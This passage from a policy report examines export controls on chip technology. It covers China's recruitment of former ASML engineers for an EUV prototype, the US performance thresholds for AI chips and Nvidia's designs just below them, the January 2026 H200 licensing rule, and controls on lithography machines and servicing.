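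The Netherlands has concentrated on universities. A draft law of April 2025 would have the government screen researchers and master's students of any nationality before they work with sensitive technology. An earlier regulation kept Iranians out of certain nuclear-related courses and sites, but the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against it in 2012 because it discriminated without sufficient justification. Dutch courts also punish leaks, and in July 2025 one sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia.

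China goes furthest in restricting departures. Besides its October 2025 rules on rare-earth work abroad, it has used less formal measures. In 2025 the authorities reportedly asked rare-earth companies to list their technical experts and had some of those experts hand in their passports. They also reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. Hundreds of Chinese engineers left the Indian factories where Foxconn assembles iPhones, apparently because Beijing did not want their skills to spread. Most of these measures would be hard for a democracy to copy, because engineers could challenge them in court.

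### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes the most important known case of a state acquiring a protected stage by hiring engineers. According to two people with knowledge of the project, a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. ASML was the only company that had built such machines, and it told Reuters that it had never sold one in China.

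China began an aggressive campaign in 2019 to recruit chip specialists working abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home, according to government policy documents that Reuters reviewed. The project's main targets included recently retired Chinese-born engineers, who had sensitive knowledge but fewer professional ties to hold them back. Two current ASML employees who are Chinese nationals said recruiters from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that coordinates much of the work, had been approaching them since at least 2020. Other sources said some recruits with foreign citizenship received Chinese passports and kept their old ones, although China officially prohibits dual nationality.

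One ASML veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former colleagues, who were also using aliases. Nobody outside was to know what they were building or even that they were there. At Huawei, employees on chip teams often slept at work during the week, and managers kept the teams apart so that few people understood the whole project.

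The engineers took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the final buyer. Sources also mentioned export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while a camera above each desk recorded every step. Those who succeeded earned a bonus.

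An ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The team couldn't match that size, and its prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, making it many times larger. The prototype generates EUV light but had made no working chips by December 2025. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that China was still far behind ASML in October 2026.

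The account depends mostly on a few anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. But it is detailed, and patent filings, recruitment notices and auction listings support parts of it.

### What the engineers brought with them

Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been almost impossible without the ASML veterans. This fits what Collins found with the laser. The recruits contributed most to the part of the machine they had worked on before. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The light source is also the part of the copied machine that works. To make EUV light, a machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and a newcomer could get this wrong in many ways.

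The optics were the prototype's main weakness. The mirrors in ASML's machines take months to make, and ASML buys them from the German company Zeiss, so an ASML engineer may know exactly what a mirror has to do without knowing how to polish one. An institute in Changchun found a way to bring the light into the prototype's optical system, but that system still needed a lot of work. In March 2025 the institute was offering lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries.

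Each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that owning a machine or its parts can speed up work on components and reveal some design choices. Ownership does not provide relationships with suppliers, the ability to keep the machine running, or experience in making the parts work together. Former employees can supply some of that experience, but only for the parts of the system they knew.

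ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers began commercial production with its machines only in 2019. Low and colleagues therefore start from the late 2030s in estimating when China will have EUV machines in large-scale commercial use. The 2028 and 2030 dates are earlier because they refer to getting a prototype to produce working chips. If both estimates are roughly right, the recruits have brought China to the start of the longest stage, which is turning a prototype into a machine fit for commercial production.

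Few existing controls could have stopped these engineers. Most were apparently Chinese-born former employees of the Dutch company ASML, so the American rule on US persons did not apply unless they had US citizenship or permanent residency. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former staff. The company won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing. A duty to seek permission before taking a foreign job would have formally applied to them, but the Netherlands could hardly have enforced it against someone who had already retired to China.

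The recruitment campaign started in 2019, just after the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales. Engineers who can help build a machine are worth far more to someone who cannot buy it. A state that puts a machine under export control should therefore expect recruiters to approach the people who make it, and plan for this before the control takes effect.

### Do the controls drive talent away?

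Critics of these restrictions argue that the leading country depends on the people it is restricting. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites figures showing that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at the main AI conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. In the US defence industry, half the workers with advanced science and engineering degrees were born abroad, according to a finding quoted in the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024).

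Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that excluding people by nationality reduces American research and speeds up China's efforts to do without American research. The classic example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The United States withdrew his security clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of being a communist. When he tried to leave, it restricted his movements for five years, partly hoping his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the missile programme for decades. The delay made little difference, because he could train other people and judge which projects would work.

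The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and ended it in 2022, after several cases against academics had collapsed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities for a study published in 2023. Of these, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The results suggest that prosecutions frighten many more people than they target, although researchers who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave.

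The figures on foreign-born staff show how much the United States would lose if all those staff left, but not how many would leave because of a particular control. For example, an engineer might accept a background check but refuse a job with a permanent travel ban.

Under an approach set out in Just Security, AI companies would match their vetting of each employee to the damage that person could do. For most staff, they would check only immigration status and government lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, business interests and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could copy a model's weights would face the strictest checks, repeated over time. American arms export rules already contain a similar test for some foreign employees, based on their contacts instead of their nationality alone.

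The recent prosecutions support this approach, since the accused in the TSMC and Samsung cases were largely insiders working in their own country, whom a nationality rule would have missed. But a person's contacts are harder to check than their nationality. California law gives job applicants the right to see many background reports, which makes companies reluctant to commission one on foreign influence. Some rules still depend on nationality. The arms export rules set a policy of refusing Chinese nationals, and the June 2026 order on two Claude models shut out Anthropic's foreign staff regardless of what they worked on.

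### Warning signs

Companies usually notice a loss late, but the cases contain signs that somebody could have looked for.

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Recruiters contact serving staff | Huawei's approaches to ASML employees |
| Several experts retire and then disappear from view | The Shenzhen engineers working under aliases |
| A former colleague asks for technical details | The Tokyo Electron case |
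| Someone copies steps that the job does not require | The Samsung researcher's alleged handwritten notes |
| Unknown companies buy old machines and parts | Intermediaries that bought for the Shenzhen project |
| Former staff file patents in the same field | Lin Nan's team in Shanghai |

Recruiters' approaches to staff are probably the most useful sign because they come first. Staff will report an approach only if doing so doesn't put them under suspicion, which is another practical reason not to treat a nationality as a risk. Patents appear last, but they can show which parts of the technology a rival has mastered.

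### Pay or law

A company can also try to keep engineers by paying them. Suppose 200 engineers understand the critical parts of a machine, and the company pays each of them $100,000 a year for five years after retirement to advise it and work for nobody else. This would cost $100 million, less than half the price of one EUV machine. Each engineer would receive $500,000, within the range of the signing bonuses China offered.

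Money won't keep every engineer, because some want to go home and others want to run their own laboratory. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009, by most accounts because the company had passed him over for promotion. He later joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, and helped it catch up by several generations. Offering him a better job might have protected TSMC's technology more than the lawsuit did.

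The law works best against people who take documents, since a court can identify what they took, and against those who still have a career or family in the country. It works badly against people who take only their skill. A permanent ban on joining foreign competitors would also discourage students from entering the field. It seems better to pay a small number of people generously and ban them from joining such competitors only while their knowledge stays current. In chipmaking, the details of a process may stay current for two or three years, but the judgement of someone like Liang may last much longer, so the employer has to rely mainly on making that person want to stay.

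## Setting the performance limits for AI chips

Governments usually control products by setting a numerical performance limit, because a product's performance can be measured more exactly than an engineer's knowledge. A product that reaches the limit needs a licence. Such a limit is easy to apply because the manufacturer, a customs officer and a judge can all look up the same figure on a chip's data sheet. Manufacturers can also use it to work out how powerful a product they can sell without a licence. The US limits on AI chips, which BIS introduced in October 2022 and has revised several times, have had both effects.

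### The two measures

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). AI models rely mostly on one calculation repeated an enormous number of times, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count this as two operations. The numbers can be stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. TPP allows for this by multiplying speed by length:

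TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds about twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but these do not count.

The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits it performs half as many operations, so its TPP is the same.

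The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

The H100 covers 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 19.4. Without a density limit, a company could divide a powerful processor into several small ones that each fell under the total processing performance (TPP) limit, then join them.

BIS set the current thresholds in October 2023, and Morrison Foerster list no change to them in the November 2026 rule. A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if it meets the criteria in any row of the table.

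| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, are controlled only from a TPP of 4,800.

### Designing to the limit

The original rule of October 2022, which had no density test, covered chips that scored 4,800 or more on essentially the same measure of computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS had evidently set both limits to cover Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

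Fast links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly have to share results. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by slowing only the links. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia slowed them to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 had the full 8-bit computing power of an H100. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to make better use of the slower links.

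BIS dropped the link test in October 2023 and introduced the thresholds above, which both chips exceeded. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368, just below 2,400. That gives a density of 2.9 on a processor the size of an H100's, under the 3.2 limit. In effect, Nvidia was making a very large chip and leaving most of its computing power unused.

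| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 37 | 8,000 |

The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the company is now replacing with a faster one called Rubin. The B300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a performance score of 60,000 (15,000 × 4).

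Nvidia also redesigned its RTX 4090 gaming card to stay below the limit. The original has a TPP of about 5,285, so the 2023 rule covered it, while the version for China has a TPP of about 4,700. Such redesigns are legal. Each took Nvidia weeks or months, while BIS needed a year to close the first gap and about eighteen months to close the second, which gave buyers time to stockpile. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese antitrust conditions from 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips.

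### Memory

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power, but its memory is faster, which makes it better for some work. A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read all the weights about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 can answer a single user faster.

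The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because it can then read the weights once for all of them and computing power becomes the limit. Training also processes a lot of text at once, so the H20 is much worse at it. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training far more than running finished models. That may have been a reasonable priority in 2023, but running models has since become a large part of AI computing, and some training methods depend on a model generating huge numbers of trial answers.

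The speed comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In December 2024 BIS required licences to send HBM to China, including memory made in South Korea. The limit is again a density, which PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* gives as 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of the type called HBM3 moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers a little over 100 square millimetres, so its density is several times the limit.

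The control on HBM was aimed mainly at China's own AI chips. Huawei can design a processor and have it made in China, but without HBM the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Some experts quoted by the Congressional Research Service regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend chips, and China has reportedly pressed the United States to relax the control. HBM production meets the test for a stage worth protecting more clearly than most stages do, because few companies make HBM and China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has been years behind them.

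The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applied only to memory sold separately, so HBM could still reach China inside a finished H20. BIS closed this gap in April 2025 with a letter telling Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds. Nvidia then designed a card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, whose ordinary graphics memory ran at 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the reported new limit of 1,400.

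Four months later BIS licensed the H20 after all, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute bars BIS from charging for licences. China raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX card.

### The January 2026 rule

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the computing power of an H100 and faster memory, and its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the change into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which kept the existing thresholds. BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications to export chips above those thresholds to China, but it now reviews applications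 case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

These limits also follow the specifications of existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The B300 far exceeds both limits.

To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

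- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The computing power shipped to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, is at most half of what American customers have received of the same product since its launch.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely, and the buyer screens its own customers.
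- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment before it leaves.

The first and third conditions make it pointless to redesign a chip for China on this route, because exports are capped at half of the chip's American sales and a chip made only for China has none. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new policy covers only direct exports from the United States. BIS still presumes refusal for shipments from other countries and for data centres that Chinese companies run abroad.

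The testing condition is also meant to let the government collect its share as an import duty, which seems to avoid the constitutional problem with the H20 deal. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring each one into the United States for testing before exporting it to China. A day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips that are not for American use. As *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains, the tariff would presumably apply to chips that arrive for testing.

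The tariff shows how narrowly officials can set a performance limit. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), it applies to chips in two bands. The first, which includes the H200, covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000. The second, which includes the MI325X, covers a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. The H100's TPP is within the first band but its memory bandwidth is too low, so it appears to avoid the tariff while still qualifying for case-by-case review.

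### What reached China

The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

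The main obstacle was the Chinese government. Customs officers stopped clearing H200s in January, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. By August China was letting small batches in. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, says that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although the United States had cleared such companies to buy up to 100,000 each. Chinese regulators wanted the two companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland and said Hong Kong was acceptable.

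By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American and Chinese rules probably explain the location, and Hong Kong may have been the only place that suited both. American export law treats it as part of China, so a sale there can qualify for case-by-case review, while Chinese customs law treats it as separate from the mainland.

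A stockpile of that size is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and was no longer shipping them. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At roughly $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Some of the stock may have come through other sellers, Nvidia may not yet have counted some of it as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

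### The dispute over selling

Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters think Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, while a ban would lead those developers to buy from Huawei. Sales also pay for Nvidia's research. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as calling such a withdrawal "a disservice to our country".

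Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the January rule contradicts itself. He thinks its conditions would block most or all sales if BIS applied them faithfully, but would protect very little if BIS applied them loosely. AI chips and HBM were already scarce, so an exporter could hardly guarantee that no American order would suffer. He also doubts that BIS could prove a certificate was false. The likely buyers include Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. McGuire favors denying China all AI chips.

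Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so the cap would allow about 1 million for China. McGuire's main estimate is that these would add 250 per cent to the AI computing power China would install in 2026 using only its own chips, which implies a baseline equivalent to 400,000 H200s. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips that year. Each has a TPP of about 12,500, so together they would match about 470,000 H200s, before counting chips from other Chinese makers. McGuire's baseline is therefore plausible, though perhaps a little low.

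But far fewer than a million H200s arrived. If five companies received 10,000 each, the addition was about an eighth of McGuire's baseline. Releasing the Hong Kong stock, if it is as large as reported, would add another 150 per cent. McGuire's figure was a fair warning about what the rule permitted, but Beijing did most to keep the actual number down. The approvals also suggest that BIS did not treat the supply conditions as a serious obstacle.

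The administration's argument about dependence has fared worse. Selling a chip can keep a country dependent only if its government lets people rely on the chip, and China did not. In July, The Information reported that officials wanted companies to use the H200s they received for training and to prefer Chinese processors for running models. If China keeps to this, it will get American help with training, where its own chips are weakest, and reserve the rest of the market for its own industry. Huang was right that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export limits. If the aim is to keep developers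 on Nvidia's software, sales of permitted chips already do much to achieve that.

The H200 sales also pay for little research. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, and Kress expected demand for newer chips to make up for the lost Chinese business. Lost sales would matter more if Nvidia had unsold chips.

McGuire's proposed total ban also has a weakness, because it would force Chinese buyers to support domestic suppliers, as their government wants. But China was already pushing them to do so while the United States was offering to sell, so a ban would probably have only a modest additional effect. The quantity of chips matters more in the short term, and on present evidence the case against large H200 sales is stronger.

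### Choosing the kind of limit

| Kind of limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Simple, and stricter over time as the best chips improve | Manufacturers design just below it, and it eventually covers ordinary products |
| Threshold that moves with the best chips | Keeps ordinary products out and costs fewer sales | The rival's chips improve at the same rate as the leader's |
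| Quantity cap | Limits total computing power | Somebody has to count, and smuggled chips escape the count |
| Ban by end user | Leaves civilian trade alone | Buyers can resell, rent out or reorganise |

A fixed threshold leaves permitted chips further behind the best ones as the technology improves. The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's computing power in 2023 but has only about a twenty-fifth of the B300's, and BIS did not need to act for that gap to widen. But gaming cards improve too, and a limit left unchanged for ten years will eventually cover products with no military importance.

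If BIS instead allowed China to buy any chip with up to a quarter of the TPP of the best American one, the limit would have been about 4,000 when the H100 was the best. With the B300 it would be 15,000, almost enough to admit the H200. The ratio between the chips would stay the same, but China could buy more computing power with each generation. McGuire fears that the January rule will lead to something similar. He calculates that if BIS extended its formula to the Blackwell generation, China could buy 2.5 million of the chips in 2027 and add more than ten times as much computing power as it could with domestic chips alone. The rule covers only chips already on sale in January 2026 and sets fixed limits, but its logic would make that extension easy to defend.

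Banning sales to particular end users works badly for chips because computing power is easy to share. Companies can also get around the list of banned users. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on the Entity List, sold its phone business Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese state and reportedly moved some research teams to Honor. BIS did not add Honor to the list, so Honor could buy American technology again.

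The United States is trying to limit the total computing power available to a rival, and a cap comes closest to doing that. But the January version sets China's limit at half of what Americans have bought, which is no measure of how much computing power in China would be dangerous. It also counts each product separately, so McGuire thinks another million H100s might be allowed on top of the H200s.

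Chips below the licensing thresholds don't count towards the cap, and there may be many of them. If each of the 3 million RTX Pro cards had a TPP of 2,000, the order would have as much computing power as about 380,000 H200s. The cards' slower links and memory would make them less useful for training, but they could run a great many models. It would make sense to keep fixed thresholds for both computing power and memory bandwidth, and to add a single annual cap on everything sold to China below them. BIS already adds up TPP this way for foreign data centres, where its November rule limits the computing power supplied to Chinese companies to a TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

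## Controlling the machines that make chips

A performance limit on AI chips restricts only what China buys from abroad. China also makes its own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors. To slow that production, the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chipmaking machines, especially the lithography machines that print the circuits.

### Why control the machine

Machines are much easier to control than chips. ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), while Nvidia sells millions of AI chips. A smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase, but a lithography machine travels in many crates and needs the manufacturer's engineers to assemble it. The buyer then depends on the manufacturer for repairs, spare parts and software, so a government can tighten controls years after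 the sale.

Export controls on chipmaking machines are hard to target because the same machine can make chips for both missiles and washing machines. Banning all exports of the machine stops a lot of harmless production, and banning exports only to certain plants requires knowing what each plant makes.

### How lithography works

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. Other machines then etch material away or deposit new material according to the pattern. A plant repeats this dozens of times to build a chip in layers.

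The finest line that a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

finest line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's process and is about 0.3 in good practice. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre:

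0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nm

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and most EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33:

0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

Chipmakers' process names do not match the widths of the lines on their chips. The finest lines on a "7 nm" chip are about 20 nm wide, and those on a "28 nm" chip are about 45 nm wide, so an immersion machine can print the finest lines in a single exposure on the 28 nm chip but not on the 7 nm chip.

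The table compares the two kinds of machine, using data from the research firm TrendForce (2025) and prices from TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | A laser | Droplets of tin that a laser heats until they glow |
| Optics | Lenses | Mirrors, because glass absorbs EUV light |
| Path of the light | Air, then water | A vacuum, because air absorbs it too |
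| Price | Nearly $90 million | More than $200 million |

Combining speed with precision is another difficulty. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour and place each layer within 2.5 nm of its intended position, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. At that rate, the table carrying each wafer has to move to nearly a hundred positions in about 11 seconds.

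A rival would also have to replace ASML's suppliers. Low and colleagues report that the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the EUV optics works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of it. ASML bought its light source supplier, Cymer, in 2013, and its contracts forbid core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML during more than a decade of development. Nikon and Canon had made lithography machines for decades but failed to commercialise EUV.

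### Making finer chips with older machines

Chipmakers can print finer patterns on a DUV machine by splitting one layer into several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. The machine might print every second line first, then fill in the lines between. The later exposures have to line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, and each adds etching and cleaning steps that can cause defects.

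Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers, and each exposure, with the work that follows it, leaves 99 per cent of the chips usable. An EUV machine needs one exposure per layer, while a DUV machine needs four:

EUV: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

DUV: 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

The DUV plant loses a third of its chips, compared with a tenth at the EUV plant. It needs about 60 exposures for each good chip (40 ÷ 0.67), while the EUV plant needs 11. If the success rate per exposure falls to 98 per cent, the EUV plant still gets 82 per cent good chips, but the DUV plant gets only 45 per cent. Small weaknesses in a machine therefore cause much larger losses when a chipmaker relies on multipatterning. The losses are greatest for AI processors, because they are large and a large chip is more likely to contain a flaw.

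Withholding EUV machines has not stopped China from making advanced chips, but it has made them expensive. SMIC makes 7 nm chips for Huawei on ASML's DUV machines. Low and colleagues reported in June 2026 that SMIC had apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nm, while TSMC was already producing at 2 nm.

### The controls from 2019 to 2025

Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. The United States had less power over DUV machines, because no American company makes them. But American companies lead in much of the etching, deposition and inspection equipment. The October 2022 rule restricted sales of this equipment to Chinese plants that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, or advanced memory. It also restricted sales of parts to Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines.

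Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's newer immersion lithography machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards. A month later the United States extended its own rules to two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when destined for advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024.

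These steps left China plenty of time to buy machines. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by Low and colleagues' count, and Tom's Hardware puts China's share of ASML's system sales at 41 per cent in 2024. Some of these machines went to plants that made only older chips, as the rules allowed, but their owners could later use the same machines to make more advanced ones. A House of Representatives committee complained in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that country-wide controls had kept only the most advanced equipment out of China.

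In December 2024 BIS added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List and extended its export controls to more equipment, including some that can make both old and new chips. Until then, AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, had been on a list of approved buyers that could import many American dual-use goods without individual licences, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States had for more than two years restricted China's chip plants while making it easier for one of their main domestic suppliers to buy American parts.

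### Servicing, parts and the bill before Congress

A ban on sales does not cover the machines China already has. In April 2026, members of Congress therefore proposed the MATCH Act, which would also restrict servicing. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) lists repairs, software updates and training among the services that could be affected. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill as introduced would have banned DUV exports to all of China, named five Chinese companies for stricter treatment and given allies 150 days to adopt similar rules.

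The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version that went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has a more careful test. Officials would identify "key chokepoint" equipment every year, and would have to consider whether China or another country of concern makes comparable machines in high volume. This is sensible because a control would lose its justification once China could supply itself. Officials would also examine components, such as DUV light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer flat. Allies would have 240 days to match the American controls, and the law would expire after five years.

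On 8 December 2026, House Republicans released a defence bill containing a softened MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, the critic of the H200 sales, told Reuters that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on the bill within days. The Dutch trade minister flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. According to ABC News, the investment research firm Morningstar thought the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, but expected other customers to buy most of the machines.

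Restrictions on servicing would probably affect Chinese output sooner than any further ban on sales, because ASML machines print every advanced chip that China makes. The timing is hard to estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese plants are already preparing by using independent engineers and parts from unofficial dealers to keep older machines running. Iran lost American support for its F-14 fighters in 1979 and kept some flying for decades with smuggled and home-made parts. Unreliable machines would do more harm to a chip plant, though, because it loses money whenever one stops, while a fighter is still useful if it flies once a week.

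### What Chinese companies can now make

In July 2026, reports emerged that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital. It had taken in teams from two older lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), gives planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expected to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027.

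Aishengna has to supply only China, so its output can be compared with China's imports as well as with ASML's worldwide output. China imported about 45 DUV machines a year from 2021 to 2024, so 20 a year from Aishengna would be substantial if the machines worked well. But the design resembles an ASML model from about 2008, and many critical parts come from Japan. Delays at suppliers have already limited production.

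Chinese companies have done better with other equipment. The table shows their share of the Chinese market in 2025. The photoresist figure comes from James (2026) in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, and the other figures come from Tom's Hardware.

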